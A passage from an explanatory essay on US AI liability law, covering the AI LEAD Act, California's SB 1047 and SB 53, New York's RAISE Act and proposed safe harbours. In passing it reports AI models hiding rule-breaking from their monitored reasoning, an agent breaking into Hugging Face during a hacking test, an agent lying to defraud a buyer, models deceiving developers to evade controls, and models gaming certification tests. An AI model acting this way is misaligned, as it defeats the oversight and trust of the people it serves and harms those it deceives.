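An engineer can draw and price a guard for a lawnmower blade, but a language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that are set automatically during training, and nobody can point to the one that should have been different. The bill avoids much of this problem by defining design to include the choice of training data, training, testing, auditing and fine-tuning. The claimant only has to propose a different way of producing or controlling the model, not different weights. The definition also covers "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the product. This partly answers Ramakrishnan's doubt that design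 law fits dispositions that no designer chose.

The bill gives no examples of such alternatives, but its definition would support several.

| Alternative | What it might mean in the bleach case | The developer's likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Another training mix | Add safe replies about household chemicals and remove dangerous ones | Other answers would get worse |
| A stricter grader | Give dangerous advice a low score even when users like it | The model would refuse harmless questions |
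| A filter | Have a second model check replies before users see them | Every conversation would become slower and more expensive |
| A later release | Test longer and fix the failures found | The tests might have missed this failure |

A filter is the easiest of these to prove, because an expert can add it to the released model and rerun the man's conversation without training anything. Training a model from scratch on a different mix could cost far more than his claim is worth, so his expert would probably fine-tune a copy of the released model instead. To argue for a later release, he would have to show what the developer would have changed in the extra time, since delay alone doesn't change the weights.

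Barnes & Thornburg expects it to be hard to identify a defect that existed at the time of sale, because AI systems keep learning. This is less of a problem for most chatbots, because developers usually fix a model's weights before releasing it and can keep a copy. Experts could then test the version that answered the man, along with its system prompt and any memories it had stored about him.

The firm also advises companies to record the alternatives they considered and the reasons for their choices. Plaintiffs would ask for those records, so a developer that rejected a safer version would need a reason it was willing to give a jury.

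### Comparing two versions of a model

The developer's next version would often be the obvious comparison, as with the retrained GPT-5 of October 2025. But federal courts, like California's, do not let claimants use a later improvement to prove negligence. Federal courts also exclude it as proof of a defect. They may allow it for another purpose, such as showing that the improvement was feasible if the developer disputes this. Claimants would therefore also look to competitors' models and to unreleased versions saved during training.

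A fair comparison would use conversations that neither version had seen in training. Experts would run both versions under the same settings, and graders would score the replies without knowing which version produced them. Suppose the released chatbot gives dangerous advice in 60 of 2,000 conversations about household chemicals (3 per cent) and the alternative does so in 10 (0.5 per cent). Suppose also that the alternative refuses 100 of 2,000 harmless questions, while the released version refuses 40.

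The alternative's advantage depends on how often people ask each kind of question. If harmless questions are 100 times as common as dangerous ones, the alternative would add 120 needless refusals for every dangerous reply it prevented. That may still be worthwhile if dangerous replies often injure people, so a jury would need an estimate of how often they do.

Small tests can mislead. If the experts had run only 200 conversations and found six dangerous replies from one version and one from the other, the percentages would be the same. But a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight if the two versions were equally safe.

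The man must also show that the alternative would have spared *him*. Suppose that it introduces no new failures and that his conversation resembles those in the larger test. It prevents five in six dangerous replies, so it would probably have prevented his. An alternative that reduced the rate only from 3 to 2 per cent would prevent one in three, so he could not show that it would more likely than not have helped him, even if it would have prevented thousands of dangerous replies to other people. Unless judges relax the rule, as Ramakrishnan says they often do, claimants would have trouble relying on any improvement that prevents less than half of the failures.

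Experts could get better evidence by replaying his conversation many times on both versions. This works for a single question about mould, but not for an exchange that lasted months, like Adam Raine's. Raine's later messages depended on the chatbot's earlier replies, and nobody knows what he would have written to a different model.

Tests can also make an alternative design look safer than it is. If a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions breaking a rule, the model may learn to omit this from its reasoning and still break the rule. A court that accepted this as a reasonable alternative design would encourage developers to build models that are harder to monitor.

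### Arguments over the bill

In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Hawley compares AI with a defective toy car that injures a child, whose parents can then sue the manufacturer. In their one-page case for the legislation, also from the committee, the sponsors stress that the bill leaves developers to decide how to make their products safe.

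NetChoice (2026), a trade association, rejected a similar comparison when it opposed a strict liability bill in Illinois. It argued that a defective brake pad fails in a predictable way, while nobody can foresee every failure of an AI system. NetChoice accepts negligence as the right standard, so its argument applies to strict liability and not to claims of careless design. Supporters of strict liability could reply that a developer is still better able than the man with damaged lungs to bear the cost of an unforeseen failure.

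*Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, warns that developers would spend time "bubble-wrapping" their products instead of keeping America ahead in AI. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *NCOSE Supports A.I. LEAD Act to Confront AI Harms* argues, by contrast, that cars, consumer electronics and medical devices thrive under product liability. The medical example is less reassuring because suppliers of implant materials withdrew after the jaw-implant lawsuits.

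Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* argues that AI developers should not be liable for their users' crimes, just as gun makers should not be liable for murders. But under S. 2937, a user's crime alone would not make a developer liable, because the victim would still have to prove one of the four grounds. The article also quotes Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, who thinks strict liability would have discouraged the experiments behind AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, though those predictions seem unlikely to have injured anyone.

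A more serious objection concerns small developers. The Consumer Choice Center's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Gets AI Policy Wrong* warns that similar provisions in Blackburn's draft would drive away start-ups and open-source projects. S. 2937 covers almost any software that uses computation to help make decisions, and unlike the European directive, it has no exemption for free software. A student who posted a small model online would count as a developer under the bill. The bill's sponsors could narrow the definition, as a model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) does by covering only models with broad abilities that could cause grave harm without meaningful human control. A similar limit would probably exempt the student but still cover the leading chatbots, because the model bill counts severe psychological harm as grave.

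## California's vetoed duty of care for catastrophic harm and the laws that followed

The AI LEAD Act would mostly let people sue after a model had harmed them. California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), by Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent mass deaths and similar disasters, starting before they trained a model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. California and New York have since passed laws that require developers to publish and follow safety plans but let developers decide how strict those plans are.

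### From assurance of safety to reasonable care

The April 2024 draft of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) centred on "hazardous capability", meaning a model's capacity to make certain disasters much easier to cause. A developer could avoid most of the duties if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had such a capability or came close to having one. Otherwise, it needed a safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" either that the developer would not produce such a model or that its safeguards would be enough to prevent critical harm. A senior executive had to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury.

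The version that the California Legislature passed in late August used the language of negligence instead. It would have required developers to take "reasonable care to avoid producing" a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm.

Suppose a developer estimates a 1-in-1,000 chance that its model will enable an attack costing $10 billion. An extra safeguard would cost $50 million and halve that chance, reducing expected harm by $5 million. Under the modern version of Hand's test, a reasonable developer could release the model without the safeguard. Under the April draft, the state could have argued that a developer facing a 1-in-1,000 chance of such an attack lacked reasonable assurance, whatever the safeguard cost.

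The final bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at a cost of over $100 million. Critical harm included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with limited human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a human did it. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

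### What the bill added to negligence law

Three days before the veto, Choi pointed out that courts could allow negligence claims against AI developers without waiting for legislation. SB 1047 would have preserved those claims but given victims no new right to sue.

The bill would mainly have changed when a developer could be taken to court. A negligence suit needs an injury, but the state's Attorney General could have asked for an injunction as soon as a developer broke the law, for example by preparing to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Civil penalties would have been available only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. They could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and 30 per cent for later ones. If that computing power cost $200 million,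 the maximum penalties would have been $20 million and $60 million. The Attorney General could also have sought damages, including punitive damages.

Courts disagree about when a company is liable for what a customer does with its product, but SB 1047 also expressly covered harm that a model "materially enabled", including harm from users' crimes. The bill would have voided contract terms that shifted this liability to customers and required courts to disregard corporate structures that a developer had set up to avoid paying.

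A court deciding whether a developer had been careful would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it had followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. Under the bill, these factors were "relevant but not conclusive". Hand treated common practice in much the same way in the tugboat case. A developer could not have won merely by showing that it had followed its own protocol, and a protocol much weaker than its competitors' would have counted against it.

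Developers would also have had to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, hire an auditor every year, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Incidents included a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, which arguably describes the break-in at Hugging Face. The bill's ban on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk might not have applied to OpenAI's test, because it exempted "reasonable evaluation". The state would have had to argue that a hacking test with weakened safeguards and a leaky barrier to the internet was unreasonable.

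### The arguments and the veto

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 1047, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), opens by quoting an open letter from current and former employees of leading AI companies. They warned of dangers up to the loss of control over AI systems, "potentially resulting in human extinction", but they were asking companies to protect employees who raise concerns, not arguing for the bill. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor of the bill, argued that the veto was a gamble with public safety because catastrophic threats might appear quickly, according to the California State Senate. This is a good argument against relying on ordinary lawsuits, which would come too late for an unprecedented disaster.

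The bill would have been hardest on developers of open-weight models. When testing a model, they would have had to consider what others might do to it after its release. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Guide to SB 1047* that the original developer would have stayed responsible for copies that somebody else had fine-tuned for less than $10 million. Anyone with the weights can often remove a trained refusal for far less, so training a model to refuse would not have been enough. The developer might have had to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model or not publish the weights. Critics saw this as a threat to open research, while supporters could regard it as the purpose of the bill.

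Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He first objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". This objection is partly right. A state agency could have changed the computing threshold starting in 2027, but a dangerous model that cost $20 million to train would still have been exempt.

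He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings or with sensitive data, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions". This objection would be sound against a law on discrimination, where the harm depends on how someone uses the system, but it is weaker for biological weapons, because the same general chatbot can help one user with recipes and another with a pathogen. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replies that the bill mostly required developers to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. That description omits the duty of reasonable care, which would have allowed a court to find the policy itself inadequate.

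Newsom wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. On the day of the veto, he announced that leading experts would help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

### What California and New York passed instead

Exactly a year later Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which cites the experts' report. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) has no general duty of care. A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it identifies catastrophic risks, decides whether its safeguards are adequate, uses outside evaluators, protects its model weights and manages models it uses internally. It must follow this framework and publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model. SB 53 also protects employees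 who report catastrophic dangers.

New York's legislature had passed a stronger bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. According to BillTrack50, it prohibited large developers from deploying a model that could create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she thought the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the whole act with one modelled on SB 53 before the prohibition took effect.

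| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 | Final RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, costing over $100 million | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, with annual revenue over $500 million | As in SB 53 |
| Scale of harm | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property loss, in one incident | As in SB 53 |
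| Central duty | Reasonable care against unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it | As in SB 53 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10 per cent of training compute cost, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

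Newsom's objection to SB 1047's thresholds applies at least as strongly to SB 53, the law he signed. SB 53 keeps the computing threshold and imposes its main duties only on companies with high revenue. In the law's findings, the legislature conceded that smaller developers may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need another law.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists late amendments that weakened SB 53. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of the smallest company subject to the law's main duties. They also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. That limit helps explain why OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack, in which nobody was hurt and the losses were presumably far below $1 billion. SB 53 requires a report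 without any injury or loss only when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

New York's law differs in how the state supervises developers. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a legal alert on the amendments, describes a new office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. Large developers will have to register with this office and fund it. But the act does not require third-party audits or protect whistleblowers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

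### Which behaviours count as catastrophic

SB 53 and the RAISE Act define catastrophic risk in the same words, and *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, sets the same thresholds of deaths and damage. The state laws cover three kinds of behaviour by a model: giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, evading the control of its developer or user, and acting without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack or anything that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

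The last group resembles Ramakrishnan's proposal to judge an agent by comparing it with a human wrongdoer, and it covers some purely financial harm. The agent that lied about the van's engine arguably committed theft by false pretence. But at $12,000 each, more than 83,000 such frauds would be needed to exceed $1 billion, and a court would have to treat them all as a single incident. A chatbot that contributed to 60 suicides in 60 separate conversations would probably fall outside the definition too, because the deaths would not count as a single incident. The Center for Data Innovation adds that discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data are matters for other laws.

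SB 1047 also covered a model that gave someone precise instructions for attacking critical infrastructure, but SB 53's newer definition includes cyberattacks only if the model conducts them with no meaningful human oversight. An attack on a power grid might therefore not count if a criminal directed the model through each step.

A developer could turn these definitions into training targets, such as refusing to give expert help with weapons and never deceiving the people who monitor the model. Neither law requires this, and a developer can comply by describing other safeguards, such as filters or limits on who may use the model.

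### Safety frameworks as evidence of negligence

Neither law lets an injured person sue for a violation. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* explicitly rules out such suits, and in California only the Attorney General can recover the penalty. But both laws preserve duties and remedies under other laws, so a victim can still sue for negligence and use the published documents as evidence.

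Suppose a developer's framework promises that outside experts will test whether each new model would help users with chemical weapons. To meet a deadline, the company skips the test for one release. A user then poisons a town's water with that model's help and kills 60 people. The victims' families can use the framework to show that the developer foresaw this kind of attack, and the promise suggests that the developer considered the test practical and worth the cost. The families would still have to prove that the test would have revealed the problem and led the developer to fix it.

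Courts in California and New York treat a company's breach of its own rules differently. California's supreme court held in 1968 that a jury may treat an employer's safety rules as evidence of what due care requires. New York's highest court ruled in 2005 that a company isn't negligent merely because it broke an internal rule that demanded more than ordinary care. A developer sued in New York would therefore argue that its framework went beyond what the law required.

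The families could answer that this is more than an internal rule, because both states make it unlawful for a large developer to break its own framework. In California they could plead negligence per se and ask the court to presume the developer was careless. The developer would reply that SB 53 is a transparency law and was not written to protect individuals. If the attack had killed five people, the developer could add that the law concerns only incidents with more than 50 victims.

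Both laws also contain a finding that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care" in proportion to the scale of foreseeable risks. The finding does not create an enforceable duty, but it makes it harder to argue that the legislature meant disclosure to replace reasonable care. Its reference to scale also fits Hand's formula.

Frameworks can also help careful developers. Kierans and colleagues cite research on nuclear power in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough risk management records can significantly reduce a company's liability and make insurance easier to get. Such records would also help an AI developer that had kept its promises.

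Some of the most useful evidence will not be public. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, and California keeps their assessments of internal use confidential. But developers must keep the unredacted information for five years, so a victim who sues in time could ask a court to order its release.

### The incentive to promise little

A second developer might write only that it "considers external testing where appropriate". If it skipped the same test, it would probably not have broken its framework, so it would owe no penalty for skipping it, and the victims could not show a jury that it had broken a promise. Because SB 53 penalises developers for breaking commitments they choose themselves, a cautious lawyer would advise making few.

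In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, and therefore SB 53, when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance", according to Nolan (2026). The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that a violation would be especially embarrassing because SB 53 lets a company adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice". The group also argued that if the commitments were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Midas could make its allegation only because OpenAI's commitments were specific enough to break. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but when it sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, it alleged unfair competition and public nuisance.

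Negligence law limits how much a developer gains by writing a vague framework. The second developer's victims could still argue that a reasonable company would have run the test, and use its competitors' frameworks to show that the test was feasible. If every large developer wrote an equally vague framework, that comparison would help the victims much less, though a court could still find the whole industry careless, as Hand did with the tugboats.

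New York may get more detail from developers than California does. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* says the two states require identical frameworks, but the wording differs slightly. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, and the new office could write rules about how much detail is enough. The federal government may challenge such laws. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* notes that a White House order seeks to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding.

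Even with better-written frameworks, liability would still give developers an incentive not to look for problems. SB 53 requires them to publish the results of their assessments but lets them decide what to assess. Ramakrishnan wants the government or credibly neutral experts to have the power to check that developers are investigating and reducing the risks properly. SB 1047's annual audits would have been a step in that direction, but the bill was vetoed. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but the enacted law does not.

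## Bills that would shield developers who meet set safety standards

SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act let victims use a developer's published safety promises against it. Other bills would let developers use such documents, or a certificate from a private body, as a defence. These bills offer a safe harbour, which protects a developer from liability if it met stated conditions beforehand. Those conditions would replace a jury's judgment of the developer's conduct after the harm. None of these safe harbours had become law by early December 2026.

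| | California's SB 813, as proposed in March 2025 | Federal RISE Act | Illinois SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must do | Have a private body certify its model | Publish documents about the model and tell professionals how it fails | Publish a safety protocol and follow it, and publish a report at release |
| Suits it would block | Over harm from a certified model | Over errors when a licensed professional uses the model | Over disasters above a set size |
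| What ends the protection | Loss of the certificate | Recklessness, deliberate misconduct, fraud or misrepresentation | Causing the disaster intentionally or recklessly |
| Status | Signed in September 2026 without the shield | In a US Senate committee | Stalled in the Illinois Senate |

### How SB 813 lost its shield

Senator Jerry McNerney's original bill would have had private panels of experts write voluntary safety standards and certify the models that met them. In return, developers would have received civil immunity for harms that a certified model caused, according to California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). By May 2025 the bill offered only a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, according to California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). This presumption would help a developer less than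 it seems to, because a plaintiff who sues for negligence already has to prove carelessness.

Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. No developer has to hire one, and failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a developer liable. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A jury can therefore count the audit in the developer's favour and still find the developer negligent.

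Fathom sponsored the bill, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. BSA, a software trade association, objected that California's standards might differ from international ones.

### The RISE Act and professional users

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate in June 2025. The bill is still in the Commerce Committee, so it will probably expire when the current Congress ends, as will the AI LEAD Act.

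The bill covers AI tools that doctors, lawyers, engineers and other licensed professionals use in their work. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card, which describes a model's training data, intended uses, performance and known limits. It would also have to publish a model specification, which would make an alignment specification a legal condition of immunity. LegisTrack's *RISE Act of 2025* says that a developer could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety and would have to justify each redaction in writing. The developer would have to update the documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or finding a significant way the model fails, according to Particle.news' *Lummis Introduces RISE Act to Shield AI Developers From Lawsuits*.

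Suppose a doctor uses an AI tool to work out a child's dose, and the tool suggests twice the safe amount. The developer has disclosed that the tool sometimes makes this mistake. Under Senator Cynthia Lummis's bill, the parents could sue the doctor but not the developer. Lummis says this is not "blanket immunity", because professionals stay responsible for their advice (Senator Cynthia Lummis's office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025)). But if the doctor checked the dose as carefully as a reasonable doctor would and still missed the error, the parents might have nobody to sue.

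A developer could keep this protection by documenting a flaw and never fixing it. Doctors who carry the liability would have a reason to buy tools that fail less often, which would restore some of the pressure to fix flaws. The bill would also improve on ordinary negligence law by giving developers less reason to avoid looking for flaws, since they would keep their immunity if they disclosed what they found.

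The shield would not affect suits like the Raines', because their son was not a professional. It would cover a large disaster only if the disaster began with a professional's work, such as an engineer's design for a dam.

### The Illinois bill on critical harms

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) would lift liability for catastrophes but leave ordinary injury suits in place. It defines a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a frontier model caused or materially enabled. The harm must come either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a human did it.

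Suppose a developer carelessly releases a model that helps a terrorist make nerve gas. If the gas kills 60 people and injures nobody else, their families can sue for negligence, and at $10 million per death the developer could owe $600 million. If the gas kills 120, a developer that met the bill's conditions owes the families nothing unless they can prove that it acted recklessly or intentionally.

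The conditions are easy to meet. The safety protocol needs only a "high-level summary" of things like testing, risk thresholds and cybersecurity, and the bill sets no minimum for any of them. The developer must have followed the protocol "prior to the release", so it might keep the shield even if it stopped monitoring the model afterwards. It can skip both documents if it does not reasonably foresee that a new model will differ materially in capabilities or risks from one it has already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the EU's safety requirements for general-purpose models or by letting a federal agency test its models.

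The bill does not expressly remove the shield from a developer that hid a danger. A false report presumably would not satisfy the publication condition, but developers could redact trade secrets and "proprietary information", even when these concern safety.

Unlike SB 53, the bill does not require all the victims to come from a single incident. A developer facing 100 suits over suicides might therefore argue that the deaths together were a critical harm, since encouraging suicide can be a crime. A court could answer that each user's part in the conversation was meaningful human intervention.

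OpenAI backed Illinois's SB3444 in April 2026. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to Fortune (2026). Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI called it a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time". In May, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the liability safe harbour (Miller, *It's just a bill*, 2026). The bill missed its committee deadline and went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on 22 May (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

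Illinois legislators passed SB 315 instead. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes it as the first such state bill to require annual third-party audits. The bill gives injured people no new right to sue.

### Federal proposals to override state law

Negligence law is mostly state law, so Congress could end many suits against developers by overriding it. Congress could do this without requiring anything from developers in return.

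In 2025 senators voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Center for American Progress). President Trump tried again that November, calling for "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes (Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws on AI developers' liability without creating a new agency to write rules. The tech industry praised the plan (Bloomberg Government, *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws*, 2026). The plan is in tension with the administration's preference for lawsuits over new rules in the debate about rogue agents.

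The Great American AI Act is narrower. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft in June 2026. For three years it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models (quoted in ArcaMax). General negligence law does not specifically regulate AI, so suits like the Raines' would probably survive, while a statute like SB 53 would be at greater risk. In exchange, the draft would create federal rules on transparency, incident reports and independent verification (Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). It drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). One safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

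In September, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar discussed a different exchange, which included a federal duty to design the most capable models with the aim of preventing catastrophe. The bill would also override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe releases (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The senators published no text, so nobody outside the talks could tell whether victims could still sue under state negligence law. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

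### The case for safe harbours

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy and a fellow at Fathom, set out his reasons in February 2025 in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. He thinks developers cannot rely on the law staying as it is. They would have to fight liability bills in 50 state legislatures, and even if they won every time, judges could extend strict liability to AI without a vote. He also objects to the "casino dynamics" of tort suits, in which a few lucky people win huge sums.

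One compromise he suggests is for companies or a standards body to write down safety best practices. Any developer that met them would have an "effective safe harbor". A start-up that thought it had a better method could ignore the list and rely on insurance.

Fathom objects that judges and juries without technical training decide what was reasonable, and only after someone is hurt. It wants experts to update the standards constantly and give developers clear, affordable ways to meet them. Fathom also wants plaintiffs to still be able to have their cases heard in court. The version of SB 813 that California enacted fits that goal better than the one McNerney first proposed.

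Fear of lawsuits may also make products worse. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, points out that the richest companies can cover their losses while new competitors may not be able to, so liability could discourage innovation. It adds that people have raised the same concern about many other industries, and the legal system has generally allowed the suits anyway. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that American tort costs grew by 7 per cent a year between 2016 and 2022, or by about half in total. This figure does not measure how many of the payments were undeserved.

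The legal scholar Kevin Frazier supports a federal moratorium on state AI laws. In AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), he argues that judges and state legislators lack the tools to apply liability consistently. Weil replied in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) that a moratorium would leave a "regulatory vacuum". His objection is strong against a federal override of state law that puts nothing in its place, but weaker against the Senate negotiators' plan, which would have added federal duties.

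### Who should bear the loss

A reader called Cullen replied to Ball's essay in the comments on Hyperdimensional. He is apparently Cullen O'Keefe, who wrote *Law-Following AI* with Ramakrishnan. He argued that the high cost of lawsuits also keeps injured people from suing, and probably hurts them more than it hurts the developer. If cost is the problem, he would reduce it, perhaps with AI lawyers, rather than abolish claims against careless developers. Somebody has to bear the loss, and the developer could have prevented it more easily than a bystander.

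Ball answered that safety advocates focus too much on harm to bystanders, and that tort law's role should be narrow. He also cited research that casts doubt on whether liability makes companies more careful at all. If he is right, SB 3444 would weaken deterrence less than its critics fear, though victims would still lose compensation.

O'Keefe also denied that Ball's safe harbour was a compromise. Juries can now reject an industry's standards, but making those standards conclusive would let companies with a financial interest define their own duty. He expected the result to become a "rubber stamp" and thought a system with public oversight looked much better.

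### Certifiers that compete for clients

Private certifiers have a similar conflict of interest if developers choose and pay them, because a strict certifier may lose clients to a lenient one. SB 813 lets developers pay their verifiers at market rates but forbids payments that depend on the result. A verifier could still be lenient in the hope of repeat business.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much an auditor's independence can matter. Factories there usually hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report a reading as within the legal limit when it was not, and the factories cut their pollution. California could use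 the same method by assigning verifiers to developers, but SB 813 does not require this.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider the reverse of a safe harbour. A developer that wrongfully injured someone would pay extra damages if it had not hired credible independent investigators. After a catastrophe, it could also face penalties for omitting a precaution that a comparable competitor used, if the precaution would plausibly have prevented the harm. The list of expected precautions would grow whenever a developer adopted a new safeguard, whereas a safe harbour's list stays fixed until somebody updates it. Ramakrishnan doubts that even these changes would be enough without regulation that applies before harm occurs.

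### What a checklist does to training

A list of safety standards gives engineers a much clearer target than "reasonable care" does. Suppose a certifier requires a model to refuse at least 99 per cent of 1,000 published requests for help with poisoning someone. A developer whose model refuses only 600 knows what to fix, and the standard will probably make its model safer.

Another developer trains its model on similar requests until it refuses 995 of 1,000. When users approach the subject gradually over a long conversation, the model refuses only 800 times in 1,000. GPT-4o's self-harm tests showed a similar gap. Further training would cost $5 million and prevent $20 million in expected harm, so a reasonable developer would pay for it under Hand's test. But a developer with full immunity already has its certificate, so liability gives it no reason to spend the $5 million. Under SB 813 as California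 enacted it, the victims' lawyers could still show the jury the results from the long conversations.

SB 3444 would have given engineers even less guidance, because it set no standard for how a model should behave. A company could have written an undemanding protocol and met every condition without changing how it trained its model.

Certifiers can make a list harder to game by keeping some test conversations secret and replacing them often. They would also have to test long conversations and check how the model behaves in real use. Developers would then know less about how to pass, so they would lose some of the certainty that made a safe harbour attractive.

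## Strict liability, punitive damages and insurance for catastrophic risk

A safe harbour would limit what a developer owes for the harm it causes, but even without one, a developer cannot pay more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains how this weakens the incentive to prevent large accidents. Someone who is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they owe, treats all accidents beyond their means alike. A person with $30,000 has no more reason to prevent a $100,000 accident than a $30,000 one. Similarly, an electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars in damage, and then spend too little on running it safely.

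### Developers worth less than the harm they could cause

In the earlier example, a developer could spend $50 million to lower the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 1 in 20,000, which would save society $500 million in expected losses. If the developer is strictly liable but worth only $100 billion, the precaution reduces its expected liability by just $5 million, because it cannot lose more than it has, so it skips the precaution. A strictly liable developer worth $1.75 trillion, about Anthropic's value after its first day on the stock market in November 2026, would save $87.5 million and take the precaution.

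Victims could collect much less than that. A company's market value depends on the profits investors expect, and those would probably vanish after a disaster. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it registered its shares for sale and had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. At $10 million per death, $131 billion would cover 13,100 deaths if none of it went to other creditors. The owners would still lose the whole value of their shares, so the threat of ruin can make a rich company careful even if most victims would go unpaid.

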